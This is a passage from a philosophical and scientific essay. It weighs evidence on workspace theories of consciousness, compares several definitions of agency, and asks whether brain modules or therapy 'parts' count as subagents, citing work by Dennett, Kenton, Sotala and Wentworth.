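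This point is weakened by the fact that someone searching for a particular letter has to recognize that a face is not a letter before ignoring it, so people could use the category of even the "irrelevant" images. They never needed the orientation, and the signals from the prefrontal electrodes did not carry information about it. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that the task still had some influence on the category results.

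In a separate reply in the supplement, Dehaene suggested that participants became aware of each image for a moment, then turned to other thoughts before it disappeared. The disappearance carried no useful information, so they may not have attended to it, and they may never have been aware of the orientation. He also pointed out that prefrontal neurons for different contents are intermingled, while each electrode pools tens of thousands of neurons. Visual neurons respond selectively even under general anaesthesia, so the GNW also expects the lasting activity at the back of the brain that IIT successfully predicted, but classes it as unconscious.

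These explanations are plausible, but Dehaene offered them after the results, and the agreed prediction did not depend on whether people attended to the disappearance. To test them, he proposed making the disappearance interesting by having the object slip behind a screen, and asking people how long each image stayed in mind. A separate memory test had shown that people were conscious of the irrelevant images, but not for how long.

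Dehaene's reply also assumes part of what is in dispute. If someone looks straight at a face for a second and a half while thinking about lunch, his account implies that they stop being conscious of the face when the thought takes over. A critic may say that they still experience the face without accessing it. On that view, the lasting activity in the visual areas could be the experience itself.

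Later adversarial work has not settled the matter. Dehaene had said that the Cogitate Consortium's second experiment would compare conscious with unconscious conditions, but the consortium's *Publications* page listed no results from it as of September 2026. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May, describes a video-game experiment on unnoticed stimuli, but a conference abstract is too little to decide between the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to do this in monkeys and mice. Dehaene and the consortium both want studies that interfere with brain activity instead of only recording it, which is possible in animals.

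### Block's argument from overflow

Block's best-known argument that experience outruns access starts from Sperling's letter grids. In one version the grid has three rows of four letters, and a tone tells people which row to name after the grid has gone. They can name about three letters of any row. Since they could not have known which row the tone would pick, about three-quarters of the grid, or nine letters, must still have been available when it sounded. Without the tone, people can name only about four. In the form Block gave it in 2007, the argument runs roughly as follows:

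1. People say that they see all or nearly all the letters, and see them as definite shapes.
2. Their success with the tone shows that detailed information about nearly all the letters outlasts the grid.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that people experience the definite shapes of nearly all the letters.
4. The workspace can hold only about four items.
5. So people experience more than the workspace can hold.

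Workspace theorists usually accept the second and fourth steps and reject the third. In Kouider and colleagues' partial awareness account, a person accesses a few letters completely, fragments of some others, and the general fact that the grid is full of letters. The details of the rest stay preconscious until the tone sounds and the person attends to one row. Dehaene cites experiments in which a cue given after a stimulus brings it to consciousness late, so the tone could produce the experience that Block thinks was already there.

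This account has some direct support. In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider slipped false letters into the rows that people did not have to name, and people still tended to believe they had seen only real letters. Their confidence about the whole grid evidently came partly from expectation. Block could answer that they experienced the false letters as they were and misjudged them afterwards. He can also point out that people do not notice the letters turning from vague to definite when the tone sounds.

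The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* why introspection cannot easily decide the matter. People who wonder whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes find that they do, but checking may itself create the feeling. If so, concluding that the feeling is constant would be like thinking the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door. People could also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the feeling was absent two minutes ago because they don't remember it.

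Naccache argued in 2018 that an account based strictly on access can explain conscious experience without a second kind of consciousness. The partial awareness account supports him in part, by showing that Sperling's results do not require Block's third step. The results do not refute that step either, because people could not report an experience they had but did not access.

### Access, the prefrontal cortex and experience

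The dispute conflates the claims that ignition explains access, that it depends on the prefrontal cortex, and that it is experience. The first claim has the best support. Late activity falls into two groups near the threshold, even without trial-by-trial reports, and van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, reproduced the main pattern of that result from the original data. Losing the P3b as a marker does not change that support, and the Cogitate experiment did not test the claim. The claim still needs to be tested by intervention, such as interrupting the feedback to see whether people miss a stimulus they would otherwise have seen.

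The prefrontal claim is weaker. The prefrontal cortex carries some information about what people see, but in the Cogitate recordings this was little more than the category. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that it may broadcast only abstract contents. A workspace theorist could give up the prefrontal claim and keep the first claim by placing the workspace elsewhere or spreading it more widely. Boly, Koch and Tononi predict, by contrast, that people would still experience faces if the prefrontal cortex were inactive, and would lose only whatever it contributes to experience itself. A test in monkeys would need care, because inactivating the prefrontal cortex might stop a monkey from reporting a face that it still saw.

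The claim that ignition is experience has the least support from experiments. Block's argument, if sound, would show that some experiences lie outside the workspace. Schwitzgebel adds that some contents might have wide influence without being conscious. For example, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues can affect her words and behaviour throughout a talk without being constantly on her mind. A workspace theorist could require that a conscious content also be open to introspection, but that moves towards a higher-order theory, in which a state is conscious because the person is in some way aware of being in it.

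Even a perfect match between ignition and experience in people would not show whether the match holds in other animals. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of the narrow evidence base. An octopus's nervous system is spread through its body, and many of its processes run largely independently of each other. If it has no single workspace, the theory implies that it has no experience. Evidence from humans cannot show that this is right unless we already have reason to think experience must take the same form in every animal.

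## What makes a system an agent

Whether a module is an agent depends on the definition of "agent", and researchers have not agreed on one. A well-known artificial intelligence textbook counts anything we can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if taking input is sensing and producing output is acting, every computer program is an agent. A useful definition has to exclude some things, but five more precise accounts exclude different ones and differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent.

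### An agenda of its own

Stan Franklin, who also built IDA, and his colleague Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later. People and most animals meet these conditions. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its next input and it runs once, then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons. One that corrects each word as the user types might qualify, although its task is the same.

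A thermostat is a harder case. It senses the temperature and switches the heater, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept it as an agent, at the bottom of a range with humans at the top, because they interpret "own agenda" loosely enough that a designer can supply it. They concede that the resulting class of agents is too large to be useful and suggest narrowing it with further requirements such as learning or planning.

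Franklin and Graesser's definition also helps identify subagents, which are parts of an agent that are agents themselves. Sumpy, a program that looked after a computer's files, had one part that wandered through the file system, one that compressed files, one that backed them up, and one that put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part ran continuously, could sense and act independently, and had a simple agenda, so each was a subagent. In some other layered programs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts. Franklin and Graesser thought it unlikely that such programs divide into subagents.

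### Treating a system as an agent

Dennett started from the observer instead. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He called this approach the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. An observer can also predict behaviour from the laws of physics, which is the physical stance, or from what a thing is for, which is the design stance. *Dennett’s Ark*, in the London Review of Books, says we take the design stance towards a computer. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour can be predicted well from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires.

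A person is clearly an agent. If a friend says she will be at the station at six, we can predict where she will be without knowing anything about her muscles or nerves. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a Martian who traces such an event through all its physical details. An Earthling's correct prediction would seem miraculous to the Martian. Dennett insists that human affairs really do contain patterns that persist across countless physical variations, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is therefore more than a figure of speech, because it fails where there is no such pattern.

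We can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, believes that it is cold, and closes the switch for that reason. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses this example under the heading of a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation is likely to cover all of this behaviour, but a desire for food unites it. A thermostat has one kind of response to one kind of input, and a single mechanical explanation covers both, so ascribing a desire to it gains us very little. The unity condition is a sensible restriction because it requires a reason to prefer the intentional stance when a simpler one would work.

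In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something observers ascribe to them. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what we know about it, instead of asking whether it is one. On this approach, two observers who know different amounts about a system could reasonably give different answers.

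### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the same record of inputs and outputs. If the system is a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it does what best achieves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. When both explanations start out equally likely,

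P(agent) = M(agent) ÷ (M(agent) + M(device))

Here M is the probability of the observed outputs under each explanation, averaged over all the goals or rules the observer considers.

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation was that the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The device explanation was that each move depended only on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of M, so a lower score means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

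| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

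The direct path gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle turns at the walls, a simple rule explains its path much better than a desire to avoid them. The slow route still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led there.

The verdict also depends on which explanations the observer considers. For the path towards two balloons, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal. When they allowed only one goal, the path's score as an agent rose to 92.1, which made the device the better explanation. The method compares only these two explanations, so it gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of being a device's, although neither explanation fits it well.

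On one account, a system is more clearly an agent when its behavior is easier to describe by its goal than by its reactions. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game go, is a clearer agent. It only reacts to positions, but describing its reactions takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning is easy to state.

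*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock is by chance exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is perfect for the goal of stopping the water, so the method may classify it as an agent. The method also has trouble with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal can make such a short record much simpler to describe.

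### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues therefore ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. An agent would change its policy, the rule that links its situation to its action. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

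Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can go left or right. Because of ice, it reaches the square it chose only with probability *p* and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse chooses right,

P(cheese) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, choosing right gives a 70 per cent chance of cheese and choosing left gives 30 per cent. If the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, the chances reverse and the mouse should go left. They also reverse if q falls to 0.1 while p stays at 0.75. If both change, right is again the better choice. A mouse that changes its choice in this way, after repeated trials to learn from, is adapting to the effects of its choices.

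The test needs a control, because a system might respond to a change for some unrelated reason. Suppose the experimenter now decides where the mouse ends up, whatever it chooses. If the mouse had been choosing to get the cheese, its choice should no longer depend on where the cheese is. To test whether the mouse is after the cheese or a particular square, the experimenter can make the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position. If reaching a square was only a means to the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice.

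By this test, a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20 degrees is not an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on at 19 degrees and leave it on as the room got colder, because its rule would not have changed. Its designer, however, would have reversed the rule if the heater had worked like this from the start. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

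By contrast, a program that learns from reward passes the test. Suppose it uses the Q-learning rule from Pessiglione's experiment with a learning rate of 0.2, and has learned that button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives none, so its values for them are 1 and 0. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. Each press of A now reduces A's value by a fifth, so after eight presses it is about 0.17. If the program then tries B once, B's value rises to 0.20 and the program prefers B. It has changed its own policy because its actions have different effects. The program does have to try B occasionally, because A's value never reaches zero and a program that always chose the button with the higher value would press A for ever.

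If someone switches off the learning after training, the program also keeps pressing A and fails the test. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. They would therefore disagree with Orseau's group about whether AlphaGo's network is an agent after training, unless they counted the training process as part of the system.

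Whether the change must reach the system or only its designer depends on what we want to know. Kenton and colleagues often include the creation process, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from it. But if we want to know whether one part of a larger system is an agent, the change must reach that part and the part itself must adapt, or we credit it with someone else's adaptation. A plumber who cuts a plug to fit a pipe would have cut a wider plug for a wider pipe, but this makes the plumber an agent, not the plug. Similarly, a reflex is not an agent just because evolution would have produced a different one in a different world. The part must also have a way to detect the change and enough time to respond, or its failure to adapt is only weak evidence that it is not an agent.

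The result also depends on how finely the experimenter describes the system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose one. The actor chooses the action A that maximises the predicted reward Q(A), while the critic minimises (R − Q(A))², the squared difference between the actual reward R and its prediction. Described this way, the program contains two agents with different goals. In a coarser description that leaves out the predictions, it is a single agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate. The method also mistakenly counts a person and a robot as one agent when they share exactly the same goal.

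### Norms of its own

The reward learner adapts, but someone else decided what would count as a reward. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, argue that a system with only outside goals of this kind is not a genuine agent. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
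- Normativity: it regulates that interaction according to norms that arise from its own organisation.

Their clear case of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards food under the influence of its own metabolism. It continually rebuilds itself, including its membrane, it controls its swimming, and it will die if it does not find food. Their other cases meet only some of the conditions. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors do not serve any norm. A cell may benefit from taking in water by passive osmosis, but it does not control the flow.

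Barandiaran and colleagues express the asymmetry in three equations, here in a simpler notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E, p)

dE/dt = G(S, E, p)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and *p* is a condition that affects how they interact. In the first two equations, the system and the environment influence each other in the same way. The third adds that the system can sometimes change *p*. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are subject to the same forces on the way down, but the diver's own muscles ended the contact with the ground. The system does not have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. An acknowledged weakness of this account is that the person who writes the equations often decides which quantities are conditions and which are ordinary variables.

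The norms come from the system's need to maintain itself. On this account, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the network, whatever an observer wants. A thermostat fails this test because its owner chooses the temperature and the thermostat does not depend on maintaining it.

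Being alive is enough for agency on this account, but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* notes that the conditions do not mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits or large patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves and so have norms of their own. But they also require the agent to act as a whole, without a subsystem driving it. Reflexes are a difficult case for them because a reflex benefits the organism but can operate independently of the rest of it, and they leave the question open.

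### What each account requires

| Account | Goals | Action | Adaptation to consequences | Model of the world | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | An agenda, which a designer may supply | Must affect what the system senses later | Not required | Not required | Must act over time |
| Dennett | Desires that help to predict behaviour | Must be roughly rational | Expected if the system learns of the change | Ascribed as beliefs | Long enough for a pattern |
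| Orseau and colleagues | A goal that explains behaviour better than a rule does | A sequence of outputs | Not required | Assumed in working out the best action | Long enough to compare explanations |
| Kenton and colleagues | An outcome that the system adapts to achieve | Must affect that outcome | Required | Not required | Long enough to adapt |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Norms from the system's own organisation | Must change how it interacts with the environment | Changes must help to maintain the system | Not required | Must help to sustain itself |

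A system can have some of these properties without the others. The thermostat acts and persists, but it does not adapt when its actions have new effects. The reward learner adapts, but its designer chose its goal, and it has no model of the world beyond one number for each button. A bacterium may have no model of space either. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that *E. coli* can detect only changes in a chemical's concentration over time, even though an observer sees it swimming towards the source. A model would still be useful, because an agent with one could respond to a change before experiencing its effects, as people do when someone tells them about it.

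Adaptation to consequences is the most useful property for testing a module, because an experimenter can change what the module's output does and see whether the module changes its rule. A module that passes this test adapts towards some outcome, but the goal may not be its own in Barandiaran's stricter sense.

### Autonomy, function and consciousness

Writers use "autonomy" in several senses. Franklin and Graesser mean control over one's own actions, and Barandiaran and colleagues mean an organisation that maintains itself. Dehaene and Changeux used it for a brain's ability to produce activity without a stimulus. None of these is enough for agency. A wound-up clock keeps going without input, but it does not pursue a goal. The cell in the osmosis example maintains itself, but the flow of water is not its action. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) bases agency on self-maintaining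 organisation and says that agents add actions in place of mere events and goals in place of equilibria.

A function is different from a goal. A payroll program's function is to calculate wages, and it can do that well or badly, but it is not an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition. A heart's function is to pump blood, and we can explain why it is there without supposing that it wants anything. When we say what a part is for, we take the design stance. To show that the part has a goal, we need further evidence, such as a change in its policy when its usual output no longer achieves the result.

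None of the five accounts makes consciousness a condition of agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition on Kenton's, describes this kind of agency as functional, not phenomenal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) does not require agents to have mental states like those of humans. The claim that only a conscious being can have goals of its own would need a separate argument. Consciousness does not guarantee action either. A patient completely paralysed by a drug may be awake and able to hear, but unable to affect anything around them.

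## The argument that workspace modules are agent-like

The case for treating a workspace's modules as small agents rests on four claims:

1. Each module processes information on its own, in parallel with the others.
2. The modules compete to place their contents in the workspace.
3. Whatever a module places there changes what the person does.
4. Some modules learn from the result and compete differently the next time.

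If all four claims are true, some modules are agent-like, meaning they meet some but not all of the tests for an agent. This is a modest conclusion, because a thermostat is agent-like too. The first three claims more or less hold for mechanisms that nobody would call agents, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about learning, and in particular on whether the module itself does the learning.

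### Competition without competitors

Modules work at least partly on their own, but this shows only that they have a function, not that they have goals. A kidney also works on its own, filtering blood while its owner thinks about something else.

Competition for the workspace need not involve agents, although it sounds more like their behaviour because in the GNW the winner has to pass a threshold and then takes over. Things without goals can also pass thresholds and compete. In an avalanche, snow builds up on a slope with little visible effect until the load becomes critical, and then a slab breaks loose and sets more snow moving. When two streams drain the same plateau, the one that cuts down faster may extend its valley until it captures the other's water, after which it cuts faster still. Mutual inhibition between groups of neurons could be competition only in the sense that these streams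 compete.

Kaj Sotala, a writer who has tried to combine the GNW with psychotherapy, gives the competition a more detailed mechanism. Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots*, starts from experiments in which people watch a cloud of dots, some of them drifting one way, and say which way they are drifting. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire faster when the dots move in their preferred direction. Other neurons accumulate the difference between opposing groups, and the person answers when the total reaches a threshold. Ignoring noise,

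time to answer = t₀ + (threshold − start) ÷ drift

Here t₀ is the time spent seeing the dots and moving the hand, "start" is any initial bias towards an answer, and "drift" is the rate at which evidence accumulates. With a threshold of 100, no bias, a drift of 200 per second and a t₀ of 0.3 seconds, the answer takes 0.8 seconds. A head start of 20 cuts this to 0.7 seconds, and raising the threshold to 140 lengthens it to 1.0. People's thresholds rise after they make mistakes. An observer who called one accumulator eager and another cautious would be describing a head start of 20 in the first and a threshold raised by 40 in the second.

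Sotala suggests that similar accumulators select thoughts, as in the production system that Zylberberg and colleagues proposed. He uses this to explain a kind of inner conflict, such as that of someone deciding whether to join a friend in a risky venture. In his terms, one subagent holds that allies are valuable, and another that betrayal would be a disaster. If either could present all its evidence without interruption, the total might reach the threshold for a decision before the other had presented its own, so each keeps interrupting, and the person feels their attention being pulled back and forth.

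This apparent strategy could have a simpler explanation, based on research the same paper cites. In that research, negative information captures attention, and attending to an option gives it more weight. The thought of betrayal would then interrupt because it is alarming. If thoughts of the friend's good qualities came back whenever the alarm faded, the person would feel the same tug-of-war, and neither side would need to foresee the decision.

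Modules do influence behaviour, but this is weak evidence that they are agents, because a pebble in a shoe also changes how a person walks. A better test is whether a module's output would change if that output had a different effect. To pass it, the module has to learn, or represent its effects in some other way.

### A habit of confusion

Sotala's best example of a module that learns comes from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. IFS treats the mind as a set of parts somewhat like subpersonalities. "Exiles" carry painful memories, "managers" try to keep anything from stirring them up, and "firefighters" distract the person once the pain has started. Sotala's *Sequence introduction*, the first essay in his series on the subject, presents a model of the mind with many agents, in which global workspace theory describes how the agents exchange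 information. Sotala also calls agency a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works until some detail it hides affects the outcome. He applies this first to whole people, whom we usually treat as having one set of beliefs and goals.

One IFS case concerns a "confuser" part that distracts a person from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, doubts that the person's brain contains a sentient agent bent on causing confusion. He proposes a sequence like this:

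1. Some parts of the brain classify certain states as uncomfortable, and others work to avoid those states.
2. On one occasion, the person felt uncomfortable and happened to become confused, which pushed the discomfort out of the workspace.
3. A learning subsystem registered the relief and strengthened whatever process had produced the confusion.
4. Similar discomfort now sets off the same process.

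Sotala thinks that when a therapist asks a client to talk to the confuser, the client brings into the workspace the learned prediction that confusion will bring relief. Other modules can then respond to it. If they hold information about a better way to deal with the discomfort, the brain may rewrite the learned rule so that it no longer fires. He adds that the brain may have stored the habit together with other feelings from when it formed, so if the client was six then, talking to the confuser is in a sense talking to a six-year-old.

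On this account, parts correspond to real neural routines that do different things at different times, but they are not complete minds. Sotala describes them as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values, and thinks people can deal with them more effectively by treating them as if they were minds. That claim is about therapy, where a method can work for reasons other than those its theory gives. Sotala acknowledged in 2019 that IFS had little peer-reviewed evidence behind it.

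The confuser seems to meet all four conditions of the argument. It responds to discomfort on its own, displaces rival content, changes what the person does, and exists because of its effects. However, in Sotala's account, "some learning subsystem" registers the relief, rather than the confuser itself. If that subsystem uses the learning rule from Pessiglione's experiment, with a learning rate of 0.2 and relief worth 1, then three episodes raise the value of becoming confused from 0 to 0.49. If confusion later stops bringing relief, the value falls again. The confuser's rule adapts to its consequences only because the learning subsystem updates it, and the subsystem uses the same procedure for every other habit.

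This is a serious problem for the argument, and some of the evidence on learning makes it worse. Pessiglione's scans suggested that the striatum does the evaluating for the visual areas, and the later failures to find instrumental learning from hidden cues suggest that a visual module left to itself does not learn which action pays. (They do not count against the confuser, because the discomfort that sets it off is conscious.)

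The division may be less clean than this, since the connections that change could be inside the module even if the signal that changes them comes from outside it. Disrupting one shared reward signal could help to separate the possibilities. If every habit stops adapting, the learning belongs largely to a general system. If a habit can still adjust to new consequences, there is more reason to consider the habit itself the learner.

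A habit can also appear to defend itself. Sotala discusses a person who thought he could stop feeling upset at will and was proud of his self-control, but he had only stopped noticing the upset. His pride reinforced the habit, and the habit kept the feelings that would have shown him his mistake from reaching the workspace. A habit that happens to block the evidence against it will outlast one that doesn't, whether or not anything in the brain intends this.

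### The charge of mini-people

P. J. Eby, who has developed his own methods for changing unwanted habits, objected to Sotala's model at length in online discussions. He argued that dividing a person into many little people doesn't explain the person's agency, because each little person still has agency that needs explaining. He proposed that everyone has a limited set of built-in systems, which he compared to muscles, for actions such as punishing, protesting and signalling distress, and that the brain learns from experience when to use each one and on whom. On this view, an inner critic is the system for punishing other people, aimed at oneself, and no part of the brain wants to criticise.

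Sotala answered that his subagents had always been closer to simple programs that learn from reward than to little people. He counted a set of rules as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it by its beliefs and goals. He compared the mind to a parliament, which can act as a single agent, although predicting a close vote requires knowing what its members want and what deals they have made.

Sotala's example of a deal involves a robot that can bake cookies, touch a hot stove or daydream. One subagent, the cook, votes for baking, and another, the masochist, votes for touching the stove. A third, safety, wants only to keep the robot off the stove, so it doesn't care whether the robot bakes or daydreams. Sotala says safety will learn to vote for baking because the cook already votes for it, and that we can then describe the two as allies.

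Whether an alliance helps depends on how intentions enter the workspace. In Sotala's toy model, a lottery weighted by votes selects one intention at each step. If each subagent has one vote and a single draw decides the action, the robot touches the stove a third of the time, whether safety votes for baking or daydreaming. But Sotala also requires an intention to stay in the workspace for several steps before the robot acts on it. Suppose an intention has to win two draws in a row, and that daydreaming counts as an action. The robot then touches the stove 33 per cent of the time if safety votes for daydreaming, but 24 per cent (5/21) if safety votes for baking. Reinforcement could therefore build the alliance without safety ever representing the cook. Sotala grants that a purely mechanical description would make the same predictions.

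Eby's objection is right about the confuser. The rule "when this discomfort occurs, produce confusion" predicts what the confuser does, and adding a desire for confusion predicts nothing more. The objection is less convincing against the robot, because describing the voters by their goals quickly and correctly predicts how they will combine. Some of Eby's supporting examples are also weak. He pointed out that if we think a thermostat wants the house to be warm, we will predict its behaviour badly when someone puts an ice cube under it. Dennett could reply that the thermostat now has a false belief about the temperature, which correctly predicts that the heating will come on. Eby also noted that people can often disrupt a critical inner voice by imagining it as squeaky, which he thought would make no sense if an agent were behind it. But a real critic would also be easier to ignore if they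 had a squeaky voice.

The two views make different predictions about change. According to IFS, a manager or firefighter can take on a healthier role once the danger has passed. Eby holds that a built-in system never learns a new job, and that a person can only learn to use a different system. Eby also says that people who lose an inner critic become less critical of the same fault in others, and evidence of this would favour Eby's view. So far, both sides rely mainly on their own experience and on reports from people they have talked to, who have usually learned the vocabulary of the method they are using.

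Gordon Worley rejected subagents for a different reason. He sees the psyche as a single optimising process with inconsistent preferences, like a box of gears that sometimes mesh and sometimes grind. He compares a subagent to a theatre mask, which lets a person express some of their preferences for a while without interference from the rest. He thinks masks are useful and even predict behaviour correctly, but he likens them to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits.

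One process with inconsistent preferences is simpler than a crowd of agents, but it explains little until someone says which preference will prevail and when. For that, Worley would need something like the accumulators or the robot's votes. His view also reveals that the argument is ambiguous between modules and parts. The modules of workspace theory are specialised processes, such as recognising words, and there is good evidence for them. The parts that people meet in therapy are bundles of wishes and fears. That evidence doesn't show that the parts exist, so Worley could accept every module in the brain and still deny that any of them corresponds to a part.

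There is also a position between treating modules as small people and treating them as sets of rules. In a discussion of artificial neural networks, *ricraz's shortform* recommends looking for subagents that form in layers, from simple heuristics or lower-level subagents. On that approach, the confuser's single rule would not be enough to make it a subagent. A better candidate would combine many such rules that serve one outcome in different circumstances, much as an animal's many ways of finding food do.

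### The pizza committee

A mathematical argument seems to give firmer support to the idea of subagents. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who prefers any topping to a plain pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. This person never trades a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth represents these preferences with a committee of two, which accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and neither loses.

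| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | One agent with no committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The committee accepts a change from plain to pepperoni, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. It rejects a change from pepperoni to mushroom, or the reverse, because one member would go from 1 to 0. Its preferences are incomplete because it ranks neither pepperoni nor mushroom above the other and is also unwilling to swap them freely. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any incomplete preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which here is 2.

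Wentworth then notes that human choices often depend on what came before. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after leaving Washington, but Boston to New York after leaving Philadelphia. Representing this requires a hidden state that records where the person came from. Since the person cannot choose to have come from somewhere else, they have no preference between some pairs of states. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour approximates the decisions of a committee of agents, and bets that a complete brain scan would reveal several separate optimisers rather than one.

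The mathematics does not support that last step. The right-hand column of the table describes a single agent who trades only for a gain, and this agent makes the same decisions about the four pizzas as the committee. An observer would need another test to tell them apart, such as offering a small payment to swap pepperoni for mushroom. The single agent would accept if the payment outweighed any reluctance to trade, but the committee's pepperoni member might still refuse.

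In other cases, one agent of that kind cannot match the choices. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with a colleague, gives this example:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Together, David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they will not trade anchovy for either topping, or either topping for anchovy. A single agent that treated every such refusal as a tie would have to value anchovy the same as both mushroom and pepperoni, which is impossible if it values pepperoni more than mushroom. So the group needs at least two members. But their behaviour isn't enough to tell how many members there are. A third person who ranked the toppings cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage, from worst to best, would approve every trade that David and John both approve,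 so adding this person would change nothing. A list of the eight trades they accept would also give the same results, without any members.

To show that modules are the committee's members, an investigator would have to find something in the brain that stores each ranking and blocks trades that lower it, not just show that the rankings exist on paper. The committee also requires unanimity, unlike the usual rules for entry to a workspace. A reader of *Why Subagents?* asked whether a majority or plurality rule would better model how contents enter the workspace. Another suggested counting only the subagents strong enough to block a given decision, but added that the notion then becomes rather metaphorical.

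Wentworth later changed his mind about committees for another reason. In *Why Not Subagents?*, David and John can do better by making a contract before any trades come up. John gives up his veto on changing mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on changing anchovy to pepperoni. When both changes happen, the pizza's value to John goes from 2 to 1 to 3 and its value to David goes from 1 to 3 to 2, so each ends up 1 better off. By randomizing when each promise applies, they can keep the share of anchovy pizzas the same and turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. Once they have made every such contract that benefits them, the committee behaves like one agent with one set of values.

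If modules were agents that could make and keep such contracts, they should tend to merge, and people should have fewer lasting inner conflicts than they seem to have. Wentworth's argument has exceptions, since agents may hold different beliefs about what trades are coming, and contracts may be hard to make. But nobody has described how one part of a brain could make a binding promise to another. Lasting inner conflict is therefore at best evidence that the parts are too simple to bargain, and so unlike the utility-maximising agents in the theorem.

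### Simple parts and selfish neurons

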